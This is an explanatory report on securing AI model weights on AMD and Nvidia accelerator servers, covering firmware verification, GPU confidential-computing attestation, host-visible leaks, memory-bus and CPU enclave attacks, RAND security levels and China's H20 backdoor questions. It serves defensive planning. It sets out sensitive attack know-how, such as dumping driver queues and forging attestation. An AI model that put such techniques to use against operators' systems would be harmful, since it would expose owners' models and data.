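Nvidia publishes separate bulletins for its server hardware. One from early 2025, covering its boards with eight Hopper accelerators, included a VBIOS flaw that let a tenant with access to a GPU put it into a bad state, and a flaw that let an administrator of the server's management controller take over the controller on the GPU board. An owner who reads only the driver bulletins could easily miss both. A low count of published firmware flaws is weak evidence in Nvidia's favour, because Nvidia decides which of its internal findings to publish.

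### Formal verification of closed firmware

Since 2018 Nvidia has written some security-critical firmware in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. SPARK's tools try to prove properties of a program for every possible input, which gives Nvidia an argument for its firmware that does not rely on finding bugs one at a time. For example, if a boot program copies a header from a firmware file into a 256-byte buffer, the prover checks whether the length could exceed 256 and reports a failure unless the code rules it out. Moneta found two flaws in Nvidia's kernel modules that let a program write past the end of a buffer. A successful SPARK proof excludes errors of that kind in the code it covers.

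Nvidia started by converting two security-sensitive programs from C to SPARK. By 2022 it had trained more than fifty developers and was shipping products with SPARK components, according to a case study by AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools. The work concentrated on small, critical programs, such as those that check the authenticity of firmware images. Those are the right places to start because every later check depends on them.

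How much a proof guarantees depends on which properties Nvidia chose to prove. Most SPARK projects begin by proving the absence of run-time errors such as buffer overflows. A program without those errors can still accept the wrong signature or give a command to the wrong tenant. To rule out these mistakes, developers have to formally specify the intended behaviour and prove that the code meets the specification, which takes more work. Even a full proof would not have caught AMD's microcode flaw if the specification had named AES-CMAC as the digest.

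Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. In 2021 Adam Zabrocki, a security researcher at Nvidia, and Alex Matrosov presented an attack on boot code for a RISC-V processor at the DEF CON conference. They disturbed the chip's power at the right moment, which made the processor jump to an address they controlled. The attack would work even if the program had no errors, because the processor no longer executed it as written.

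Customers can't check any of this, because the prover needs the source code, which Nvidia keeps closed. They have only Nvidia's and AdaCore's accounts of what they proved. The proofs also probably don't cover GSP-RM, the largest piece of firmware on the accelerator, because it grew out of Nvidia's driver, which is written mainly in C. An owner with enough buying power should ask Nvidia which Blackwell firmware it has verified, which properties it proved, and whether an independent laboratory can rerun the prover on the source of the shipped version. For small boot programs, Nvidia could publish the source and the proofs without revealing much about its trade secrets.

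## Asking the accelerator to prove what it is running

The owner of a private model needs to know which firmware a server's eight accelerators are running before sending them the model, and the server's own boot record does not cover that firmware. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have been able to sign a report of their firmware since the Hopper generation. The report is part of a protected mode called GPU Confidential Computing, which is also meant to keep the server's administrator from accessing accelerator memory.

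Nvidia publishes overviews of this mode but leaves many details undefined. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of the rest by experimenting on an H100, a Hopper accelerator. They ran tests from confidential virtual machines on a server with AMD CPUs, giving each machine sole use of one GPU.

### How the protected mode starts

To use this mode, the operator has to assign the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, which relies on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The virtual machine contains the serving program, the CUDA libraries and Nvidia's kernel driver. Nvidia assumes that an attacker controls the rest of the host and can record PCIe traffic, flash a different VBIOS or move the GPU to another virtual machine. The design does not protect availability, since such an attacker can always switch the server off.

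An administrator turns the mode on in advance, and it takes effect when the GPU next resets. The GPU and the virtual machine then go through these steps:

1. The GPU boots its signed firmware, from the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) to GSP-RM. On boards that have one, a separate Microchip security chip also checks the FSP's firmware.
2. The kernel driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret over SPDM, the device-identity protocol that some of AMD's firmware also supports. Both sides derive session keys from the secret.
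3. The GPU closes most of the host's access to its registers, and all of it to the protected region of accelerator memory.
4. A verifier program in the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates and its signed report.
5. If the checks pass, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and the virtual machine starts sending it work.

On an H100 the two sides derive 44 keys: six for the GSP, six for the security processor SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines. Each of the eight copy engines has separate keys for the two directions of transfer, and for requests from the kernel and from ordinary programs. A leaked key would therefore expose only part of the traffic.

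The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so all data has to pass through a staging buffer in shared memory, which the host can also read. To send data to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts it and places the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, and writes the decrypted values into the protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Data leaving the region goes through the same steps in reverse. Each channel also counts its messages, so the GPU rejects any message that an attacker resends.

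Once a GPU compute engine has touched the protected region, the hardware also blocks it from accessing memory outside that region, so a malicious GPU program can't simply copy weights to a place where the host could read them. This does not stop an intruder inside the virtual machine, because the software there holds the session keys.

### The blocked path to accelerator memory

A CPU normally reaches a GPU through windows in the CPU's address space. One of them, BAR0, exposes the GPU's control registers, and others expose its memory. On an ordinary server, an administrator can use these windows to read the weights.

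To test how much access the protected mode blocks, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read all 16 megabytes of BAR0, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with the mode off and again with it on.

| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

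The number of fields that returned a value fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. The firewall clearly works for reads, but a register that returns zero may be blocked or may never have existed. The scan tested only reads, and a register that accepts writes from the host could be more dangerous than one that reveals a number.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows what most of the 1,042 readable fields do. The open modules and Nvidia's verification tools mention only a few registers, and the register manual is confidential. Some fields have to stay readable for the host to manage the GPU. Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia to explain what the exposed fields do and why they are necessary, and an owner placing a large order could ask for the same explanation.

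### Sixty-four measurement records

Each GPU has its own identity key, burned into fuses at the factory. At start-up, the GPU derives another key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and it uses this key to sign its reports. Five certificates link the signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. The GPU supplies two of them and the kernel driver supplies the other three. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate so that a tampered driver can't substitute a false one. It also checks with an online Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

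The verifier then requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. Each record holds the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier uses the versions to download signed files of reference values from Nvidia. It checks the signatures, then compares every record with the allowed values. If any record doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

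Gu and colleagues could only infer that SEC2 signs the report, because Nvidia attributed the signing to the FSP in a talk. Both are inside the chip's trusted boundary, so which one signs the report makes little difference to security.

### What a match establishes

All the evidence in this check comes from Nvidia, which puts the identity key in the chip, signs the firmware, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. A complete match shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia approved, but not what that firmware does. All 64 records would match even if Nvidia shipped a version of GSP-RM that copied weights into the staging buffer, as long as it published that version's hash.

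The check is still worth running because it catches an operator who has loaded different firmware. It also makes a special build for one victim harder to hide, because Nvidia would have to publish reference values matching it, and customers can compare those files with each other.

The owner's policy should name the exact versions it accepts, because an old VBIOS with a known flaw can have genuine reference values too.

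The GPU's report covers only the accelerator. The kernel modules and CUDA libraries run in the virtual machine, so the CPU's report on that machine has to cover them. A key service should require both reports before it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues also examined the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU once the protected mode is running. They found six paths:

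| Path | What it does | What remained open to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Calls between driver and GSP | manage the GPU | call headers and queue pointers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | move small amounts of data for the driver | transfer size, through timing |
| Fault reports | tell the driver about illegal memory accesses | a pointer that moves with each fault |
| Unified memory | manages the address space shared by CPU and GPU | queue pointers and completion flags for one SEC2 channel |
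| Memory erasure | clears freed memory | the erase commands and completion flags |
| CUDA | loads weights and starts GPU programs | unknown |

The calls to the GSP, which it exchanges with the driver through queues in shared memory, leaked the most. The team matched the calls against 1,588 command types in Nvidia's developer kit, then dumped the queues from the hypervisor, as a hostile host could. Nvidia had encrypted the contents of each call but left the headers readable. The queues are easy to find because the table that lists their addresses begins with its own address. An attacker can check each 4,096-byte page until one begins with its own address, which takes at most about 17 million comparisons on a virtual machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

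A host can see from the headers when calls happen and can sometimes infer their type from their length. It can also change the pointers to the next call, which might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder calls, but it can't alter what a call contains.

Erasure matters because LeftoverLocals came from uncleared memory. SEC2 checks a signature on every erase command, so the host can read the commands but can't change them. However, SEC2 can only decrypt, so it signals completion by setting an unprotected flag in shared memory. A host that set the flag early might cause the driver to reuse memory that still held old data. Gu and colleagues identified the exposed flag but did not demonstrate such an attack.

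The timing leak is smaller. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 transfers through the GSP during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that times them can tell the large ones from the small ones.

These findings let a host observe activity and, in some cases, interfere with its order, but none exposes any weights. The team reported them to Nvidia's security staff and recommended encrypting the headers and pointers as well as the contents.

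### The open modules and the CUDA path

Nvidia publishes its kernel modules, so Gu and colleagues could add their own logging and record which key protected which message. The code also shows that an earlier driver reused a general SEC2 key to sign erase commands, while the latest drivers have two dedicated keys, one of them so far unused. For Blackwell, the generation in the example server, the code suggests that SEC2 can also start the GSP, which was the FSP's job on Hopper.

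Gu and colleagues could observe the CUDA path only from outside. Through a modified copy of OpenSSL, the open-source encryption library that CUDA uses, they saw CUDA request keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. But CUDA prepares the transfers and starts GPU programs inside its closed code, so they could only reason about how it ought to protect the data. They marked both confidentiality and integrity on this path as unknown.

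This gap matters more than any leak in the table because the weights travel on the CUDA path. An auditor could read HIP and ROCR-Runtime for the equivalent path on an AMD server.

An owner can still test the path from outside with the dummy model from the leak tests, whose weights are all one recognisable number. The owner loads it in the confidential virtual machine, dumps the shared memory from the hypervisor during loading, and searches the dump for the number. Finding it would prove that CUDA had sent weights unencrypted. A clean result would be reassuring only for that release and that way of loading the model.

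### Links between several accelerators

The example server spreads its model over several B200s, and protecting one GPU does not protect the links between them. Nvidia's first releases of the mode let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU. Protected PCIe, a later mode for Hopper, supports several GPUs from driver release 570 onwards. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, unencrypted. Someone who could tap NVLink or its switches might read whatever the GPUs exchange.

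Gu and colleagues expected Nvidia to introduce NVLink encryption with Blackwell. The owner of the example server should confirm that it is available and switched on in release 595.71.05. A correct firmware report from each GPU shows this only if the measured configuration includes the encryption setting.

The staging buffer was also still in use in early 2026. Gu and colleagues write, based on the release notes for driver 590, that Hopper and Blackwell support only encrypted transfers through such buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February, added initial support for an alternative in which the hardware encrypts the PCIe link and a trusted device can use the virtual machine's private memory directly.

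### AMD's design for trusted devices

In a white paper, AMD (2023) presents SEV-TIO, its version of this arrangement, as a set of goals and warns that products may not meet them. SEV-TIO extends SEV-SNP to devices. It works with any device that follows TDISP, an industry standard for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines, so the device could come from another vendor.

1. The ASP, the security processor in the server's CPU, opens an SPDM session with a security module in the device. They agree on keys for IDE, the encryption built into PCIe.
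2. The part of the device assigned to the virtual machine enters a locked state, in which nobody can change its configuration.
3. The virtual machine retrieves the device's certificates, a report with measurements, and a description of where the device's registers appear in memory.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the ASP records that in a table that the hypervisor can't write to.
5. For each memory access by the device, the IOMMU consults the table. It allows the device to use that virtual machine's private memory but nobody else's.

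The design removes the staging buffer, so it no longer relies on software to encrypt each piece of data without missing any. The hardware encrypts everything on the link, and queues like those Gu and colleagues dumped could move into private memory. However, the ASP decides which devices may read the virtual machine's memory, so flaws in its closed firmware would expose more than they do today.

SEV-TIO is the CPU's half of the arrangement. Whether the weights are safe inside an AMD accelerator depends on what the accelerator does.

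### What AMD offers on Instinct

The firmest evidence is in the open driver, amdgpu, which can load SPDM firmware on the accelerator's PSP. AMD's engineers added this in December 2024 for PSP version 13.0.12, apparently for the MI350 series. The SPDM firmware is closed, and the driver does not show what the firmware measures or who could check the result.

For the MI350 series, AMD (2025) advertises secure boot, secure update and recovery, and "DICE Identity & Attestation". DICE is an industry scheme in which a chip derives its identity from a built-in secret and the code it has booted, much as Nvidia's GPUs derive their signing key. In a May brochure for the MI350P, a card for ordinary servers, AMD (2026) goes further, saying that the card and an EPYC 9005 server CPU together protect data in use inside encrypted, trusted environments. In the small print, AMD adds that some technologies may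 need third-party enablement and advises customers to confirm specific features with the system manufacturer.

In its architecture white paper for the MI350 series, AMD explains how an operator can divide one accelerator into as many as eight partitions, each with its own compute chiplets and share of memory. Partitions separate tenants from each other but are not a defence against the administrator who sets them up.

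AMD makes its strongest claims for the MI400 series, launched in 2026. Its white paper on the MI455X describes a root of trust in the silicon with SPDM support, and a trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O that ensures the confidentiality and integrity of data. According to the paper, a virtual machine does not need to trust the host's operating system. Links between accelerators can optionally be encrypted with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering. AMD's launch statement (2026) repeats the claims about secure boot and encrypted links and adds unspecified "hardware-based protections".

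The MI455X paper names neither a verifier program nor a source of reference values, and an owner needs both to check a report. The MI455X connects to the CPU over AMD's own Infinity Fabric, which gives the CPU direct, cached access to accelerator memory. The paper does not explain how the trusted environment keeps the host from using that access, or whether it encrypts the fabric. The 2023 design covered PCIe, so the owner should ask AMD about both points.

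AMD's Helios rack holds 72 of these accelerators. Its sales page, *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, promises "continuous attestation at every layer" and encrypted memory. The encrypted memory could be the accelerators' memory or the CPUs' memory, which AMD's server chips have been able to encrypt for years.

| Claim | Accelerators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver loads SPDM firmware | chips with PSP 13.0.12 | published driver source |
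| Device identity and attestation | MI350 series | sales brochures only |
| Protection of data in use, with EPYC 9005 CPUs | MI350P | sales brochure only |
| Trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O | MI455X | white paper, in outline |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | MI455X | white paper, with the cipher named |
| Continuous attestation, encrypted memory | Helios rack | sales page only |

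AMD claims to protect accelerator memory from the host's administrator, in outline for the MI455X and in a brochure for the MI350P. Neither document explains the mechanism, and no outside study like Gu and colleagues' has tested it. The owner of the example server should assume that an administrator can read served weights on its Instinct accelerators until AMD supplies evidence that the exact accelerator model prevents this.

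A useful request to AMD would cover a sample report, the root certificate behind it, the reference values for each firmware release, and a list of products on which the host loses access to memory. The owner can then repeat the H100 scan on an Instinct accelerator. The scan could be more informative there because AMD's published driver includes header files that name many of the chips' registers, so an auditor who found a register still readable would have a fair chance of learning what it does.

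### Attacks on the memory bus

Everything so far depends on the CPU protecting the confidential virtual machine, which holds the weights in host memory before sending them to the GPU and still holds the session keys afterwards. The accelerator's memory is in the same package as its processor, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip. Host memory is much easier to reach because a technician can remove its modules from their sockets by hand.

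In BadRAM, published in December 2024, researchers from several European universities reprogrammed the chip that reports a memory module's size. The chip then reported twice the real size, so two addresses led to the same memory cell. SEV-SNP blocked the hypervisor from using one address but not the other. This let the researchers replay old data and forge a virtual machine's attestation with equipment that cost about ten dollars. AMD responded with firmware that checks the modules at start-up.

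Later attacks put a device between the module and its socket. In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, researchers built one for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for less than a thousand dollars. Intel and AMD encrypt memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which lets someone who records the bus recognise repeated values. The researchers recovered a secret key by watching a program while it computed a signature. On Intel machines, they extracted keys that sign attestation reports.

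An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary machine look like a confidential virtual machine. The team showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protected mode by running AI workloads that appeared protected but were not. The GPU was genuine and its measurements were correct, but the virtual machine that checked them was not protected, so a key service would have released the weights to the attacker.

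Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. A model owner who rents servers therefore depends on the provider's locks and cameras, which attestation can't confirm.

### Flaws in the host's CPU

Other attacks need no physical access. Gu and colleagues cite more than ten papers on flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, and point out that any compromise of the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The attacker in these papers is usually the hypervisor, which SEV-SNP and TDX are designed to guard against.

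In Heckler, a 2024 attack from ETH Zurich, the hypervisor sends an interrupt to the virtual machine at a chosen moment, and the machine's own handler for that interrupt changes a value that a program is using. The researchers used this to get past the password checks of SSH and of sudo, the Linux tool for gaining administrator rights. On the example server, an attacker who did the same could read the weights directly from the serving program. The fix was a change to the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine, so an owner should check that kernel's version as well as the CPU's firmware.

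RMPocalypse, published by ETH Zurich researchers in October 2025, concerns the table that SEV-SNP uses to record which virtual machine owns each page of memory. While the ASP set up this table at start-up, the CPU's ordinary cores could still write to it. A single eight-byte write could break the protection for virtual machines that started later. AMD released fixes.

The example Nvidia server has Intel processors and relies on TDX, while the AMD server relies on SEV-SNP and the ASP. Researchers have broken both, so neither CPU guarantees protection. For either server, the key service should check the CPU's firmware version before the GPU's report, because a virtual machine that the host has compromised can misreport what the GPU returned.

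## Deciding how much trust open source removes

Published source code helps most against a dishonest vendor trying to steal the weights and least against an intruder who has already broken into the serving program. In either case, it helps only if the owner of the weights reads, builds and tests the code.

### Another tenant or process

A person who runs ordinary code beside the model has to get past the kernel driver, the firmware that clears memory, and the circuits that enforce the page tables. The owner of either server can search its kernel driver for flaws, and the AMD owner can also search the libraries. But attackers can read the same code, and testers found the LeftoverLocals flaw by running programs on the hardware.

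Keeping other people's code off the accelerators protects the weights more than reviewing the software does, because it removes the attacker's starting point. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels for AI developers, SL1 to SL5. At SL4 and SL5, the weights must stay on physically separate machines, such as a server used for nothing else. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet this condition.

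If customers must share a machine, fast updates matter more than source code. RAND's SL3 requires production systems to install critical security updates, including firmware and microcode updates, within seven days. The seven days start when the vendor releases a fix. Until then, owners of either vendor's hardware can repair the kernel driver themselves, but only AMD owners can also repair the runtime libraries.

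### An intruder in the serving program

The serving program, vLLM, can read the weights, so an attacker who takes it over doesn't need a flaw in the driver to steal them. Access to ROCm's source helps little against this attack, although the AMD owner can remove library functions that the service never calls. Reviewing vLLM helps more, and its source is public for both the AMD and Nvidia servers.

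The owner can also separate the weights from the code that intruders reach first. Under RAND's SL3, users reach the model through an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output, and the code that touches the weights uses as little outside software as possible. On the example server, one machine could parse requests and pass only token numbers to the machine that holds the weights.

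A limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if all of this fails. The example model takes up 115 gigabytes. Suppose its users together receive 5,000 tokens a second, or about 20 kilobytes of text. If a network device that the server can't reconfigure caps outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who uses the whole allowance needs about 67 days to take the model. RAND advises owners to assume a useful copy could be at least ten times smaller than the full weights, which cuts the time to about a week. Users would get no answers while the thief used the whole allowance, and a week is long enough for someone to notice.

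RAND suggests a much stricter limit at SL4, under which the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For the example model, that allows about 180 bytes a second, or roughly 45 tokens a second for all users together. Such a limit could suit a model of several terabytes with few users, but not a smaller model that serves the public. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), at the non-profit SL5 Task Force, also rely on hardware limits in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but they warn that other controls are necessary if the model is not much larger than its output. RAND's experts disagreed over whether such limits work at all and how badly they would disrupt legitimate use.

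### An operator with administrator rights

An operator can load a modified driver even when the source is public, and public source makes one slightly easier to write. This applies to both the AMD and Nvidia servers because both kernel drivers are public. Public source does let the owner build the driver and know which hash to expect, but the owner needs attestation to find out whether the operator loaded that build.

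The Nvidia server is stronger against this attacker. Its accelerators have a protected mode that blocked nearly all host reads when Gu and colleagues tested it on an earlier chip. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code checks in Blackwell, the generation in the example server, still depend on the CPU's protected environment, so an attacker who breaks that environment can undermine the accelerator's protection too. They want accelerators that can deny the host access without relying on the CPU.

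AMD has not yet shown that its Instinct accelerators keep an administrator out, and being able to read ROCm's source code does not make up for that. If the owner of the weights also owns the machine, the operator is an employee, and rules that limit what one person can do alone are more useful. Under RAND's SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code. SL4 also delays changes to the code that handles the weights, for example by 24 hours, so that nobody can make one overnight.

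### The vendor, or a thief with its signing key

Malicious firmware signed by the vendor passes every check on the accelerator and can probably read the weights there. Source availability makes the largest difference between the two servers when the vendor is dishonest. The AMD owner can compile the driver and libraries from source, so AMD would have to attack through its firmware. Nvidia could also attack through libcuda, a closed library that runs inside the serving program and could open a network connection by itself.

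Accelerator firmware is less able to send data out of the building because it needs a network adapter or host software to carry the data. An IOMMU can also restrict which host memory the firmware reaches, and the cap on outgoing traffic still applies. A private review of the firmware by an independent laboratory is the best available evidence about the code itself.

An established vendor has a strong reason not to steal from its customers, because discovery could ruin the business. A thief with the signing key doesn't have that reason, and an intelligence service might not either. RAND cites Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought. The agencies used the company to read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades.

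### Both servers against each attacker

| Attacker | How much source helps on the AMD server | How much source helps on the Nvidia server | What does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant or process | some: the driver and libraries are open, but firmware does part of the clean-up | some: the kernel modules are open | accelerators that run only this model; fast updates |
| Intruder in the serving program | little: the owner can remove unused library code | very little: the owner can't change CUDA | a cap on outgoing data; request parsing on another machine |
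| Operator with administrator rights | little: the operator can replace the driver | little, for the same reason | attestation, which has outside testing behind it only on Nvidia |
| Vendor or key thief | much for the driver and libraries, none for firmware | some for the kernel modules, none for CUDA or firmware | a cap on outgoing data; private review of the firmware |

The ratings "some", "little" and "much" are judgements. Published flaws and fixes support the first row, and the software's design supports the second. The third row's evidence for Nvidia comes from an H100, so applying it to a B200 is also a judgement. The fourth row has the least support, because nobody appears to have reported an accelerator vendor stealing a customer's weights.

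How open each vendor's software is matters less to a company that uses both. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang notes that OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to add AMD accelerators and custom chips to its Nvidia fleet, and that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip. The weights are only as secure as the weakest of these systems. Adding an AMD server to an Nvidia fleet gives the company one stack that is easier to read, but every copy on the Nvidia machines is still exposed to the same closed libraries.

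### What RAND and later standards require

RAND defines its levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. SL3 covers criminal groups and insiders, SL4 covers most operations by leading state agencies, and SL5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND calls its lists of measures a rough guide, not a standard. The experts it interviewed mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what SL4 and SL5 would require.

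RAND's SL4 comes closest to requiring open accelerator software. It requires "source-code auditing" of all hardware on the owner's devices, and RAND calls GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap. Neither example server meets this requirement, because both run firmware that outsiders can't read. A laboratory could audit the firmware without public source by reading the code under a confidentiality agreement, as Google did with AMD's CPU firmware.

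SL4 also calls for confidential computing when it is available. The protected environment may run only audited and signed code that never outputs the weights, and it must resist physical attack. RAND found that GPUs did not meet this last requirement. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight, where each layer must still hold if all the others fail. An open driver and an open library on one machine hardly count as two layers, because an attacker who controls the kernel defeats both.

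Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft as an addition to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so that AI developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but did not necessarily endorse every part. The draft focuses on isolated networks where a developer trains and uses its own models, so it does not fit a public service like the example.

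Their list of features to write into accelerator contracts includes attestation, memory isolation, encrypted links and tamper protection, but not source code. The accelerator must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Before accepting a delivery, the owner tests a sample of accelerators to check that the host can't read protected memory, the attestation is valid, and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. An owner can run these tests on closed products too.

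One part of the draft would favour the AMD server. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could combine approved GPU operations to extract weights, even though no single operation leaks anything. One remedy is to merge a whole computation into one GPU program and check that it can't leak data. The AMD owner could do this with an open compiler and open mathematics libraries, while the Nvidia owner would have to trust a closed compiler to translate the program faithfully.

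Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published requirements that include isolating the CPU and its memory, attesting the running workload, and limiting the operator's access. They consider both accelerators with built-in protection and designs that connect a protected CPU environment to the accelerator. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposes GPUs that can prove their identity and integrity, so that a developer can encrypt weights for particular chips. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced limits on outgoing traffic, which slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large.

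| Requirements | Source code | Attestation | Review or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL4 | audit for all hardware, and for code that handles decrypted weights | through confidential computing, when available | outside attack team with access to the owner's design and code |
| RAND, SL5 | formal verification of key hardware | as for SL4 | strict, continuous vetting of hardware suppliers |
| Thiergart and colleagues | only for critical parts that the owner develops | continuous, with tamper-evident logs | tests on a sample of accelerators |
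| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | open to audit by all parties, for the program that handles decrypted weights | of the running workload | audit of that program |
| OpenAI | not among its proposals | of each GPU | audits of data centres against security standards |

Standards bodies are still working on this. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July with talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. That month it also published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyses threats and makes basic recommendations. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the threats include vulnerable accelerators and attacks on firmware integrity.

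RAND's researchers have moved away from securing ordinary servers. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strict partitions, network links that carry data in only one direction, and formally verified components. It concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology, whereas RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. These facilities would have to run fixed software and have very limited connections. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose design. If they are right, neither ROCm nor CUDA is a good starting point for the highest level, because both are large general-purpose stacks, though an owner could at least cut ROCm down to the parts a fixed service needs.

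### China's questions about the H20

The clearest public case of a buyer fearing its vendor involves the H20, a Hopper accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let sales resume, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the Chinese regulator's reasons for summoning Nvidia. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It identified no flaw in the H20. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information and, according to Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks*,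 told Nvidia to submit proof.

Nvidia replied the following week with a blog post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its GPUs contained any of these and argued that adding them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia pointed to internal testing, independent validation and compliance with security standards as grounds for trust, but not to the source code of its open kernel modules, which had been public for three years.

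The source code for Nvidia's kernel modules would have let a reader check whether they open network connections or contain a command that disables the card. But the closed CUDA libraries can also open connections, and closed firmware runs the accelerator. An auditor who found no back door in the modules would not have ruled out one in the libraries or firmware.

The regulator could have answered more of its questions with tests. An H20 has no internet connection of its own, so a tracking or shutdown message has to pass through the host or the server's management controller. One proposed tracking method, for example, times a chip's replies to a distant server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signed reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A buyer can prevent this by blocking the server's outside connections,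 and can check a log of blocked attempts to see whether anything tried to connect.

Blocking connections would not stop a hidden timer in the firmware or a trigger concealed in the data that the chip processes. To rule those out, China would have needed the firmware's source code, a way to confirm that the chip runs firmware built from it, and probably an inspection of the circuits. The owner of private weights has an easier problem with the same vendor, because someone who steals the example model must move many gigabytes out of the building, and a limit on traffic slows that down. The limit does not help against sabotage, which can take a single instruction.

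### The fleet-monitoring client

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a service that would let customers monitor their GPUs across many data centres. It described the service as optional and promised to publish the source code of the client, a program that runs on each server and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia said that publishing the code would provide "transparency and auditability", and repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

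Nvidia has since released the service as Fleet Intelligence and put the client's source on GitHub. Publishing the source is more useful here than for a driver, because the main question is what the program sends, and a reader can find that in its code. Customers can also write a sample of the output to a local file. Nvidia says the client can't change the GPU's settings.

The client does not resolve China's questions about the chip. Its integrity check sends the GPU's measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with Nvidia's own reference values and returns a pass or fail, so the result is of little use to a buyer who distrusts Nvidia. The check also covers only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not the H20.

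The service also does some tracking as well as monitoring, since TechSpot reported that its dashboard shows where GPUs are physically located. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review report, says US Representative Bill Foster recalls Nvidia staff privately answering "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up. Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review, and an industry association it belongs to had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia was expanding its own tracking of chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

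Foster's account does not contradict the 2025 denial, which concerned the chips as they were then. But Nvidia can add functions through signed firmware, so a denial covers only the versions that existed when Nvidia made it. The owner of a private model should check each update anew. They should also keep the monitoring client off the serving machines unless they need it, because it adds another program designed to send data out.

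### Openness, attestation and secrecy

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) makes the strongest demand for openness. It proposes mechanisms inside AI accelerators that would let rival countries verify agreements about AI, and it requires them to be "fully open source and auditable" so that all parties can trust them. Attestation alone can't establish that trust, because somebody has to decide which measurements are acceptable. If China and the United States each distrust the other's choice, both need to read the code behind the measurements. An owner who distrusts the vendor needs to read it for the same reason. But published code can still hide flaws for years. RAND notes that Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used open-source Java component, went undisclosed for close to a decade. The proposed mechanisms must also resist tampering by states, and no accelerator on sale combines that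 protection with open firmware.

Other specialists put attestation and testing first. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes a data centre that outsiders can verify by combining attestation from its components with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered. The cameras would help against the physical attacks on memory that can produce false attestation reports. An owner with a small security team will usually learn more from checking what a server runs than from reading a million lines of driver code. Operators and intruders are also more likely threats than a dishonest vendor. But this approach still depends on the vendor being honest about its firmware.

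Keeping code closed may also help protect weights. Nvidia's own engineers can read CUDA, while an attacker must spend time reverse engineering it. Because model weights lose value as newer models appear, a delay of even a few months could be useful. RAND also recommends some secrecy at SL4, where a company keeps details of its weight protection confidential and runs monitoring systems that most employees can't see.

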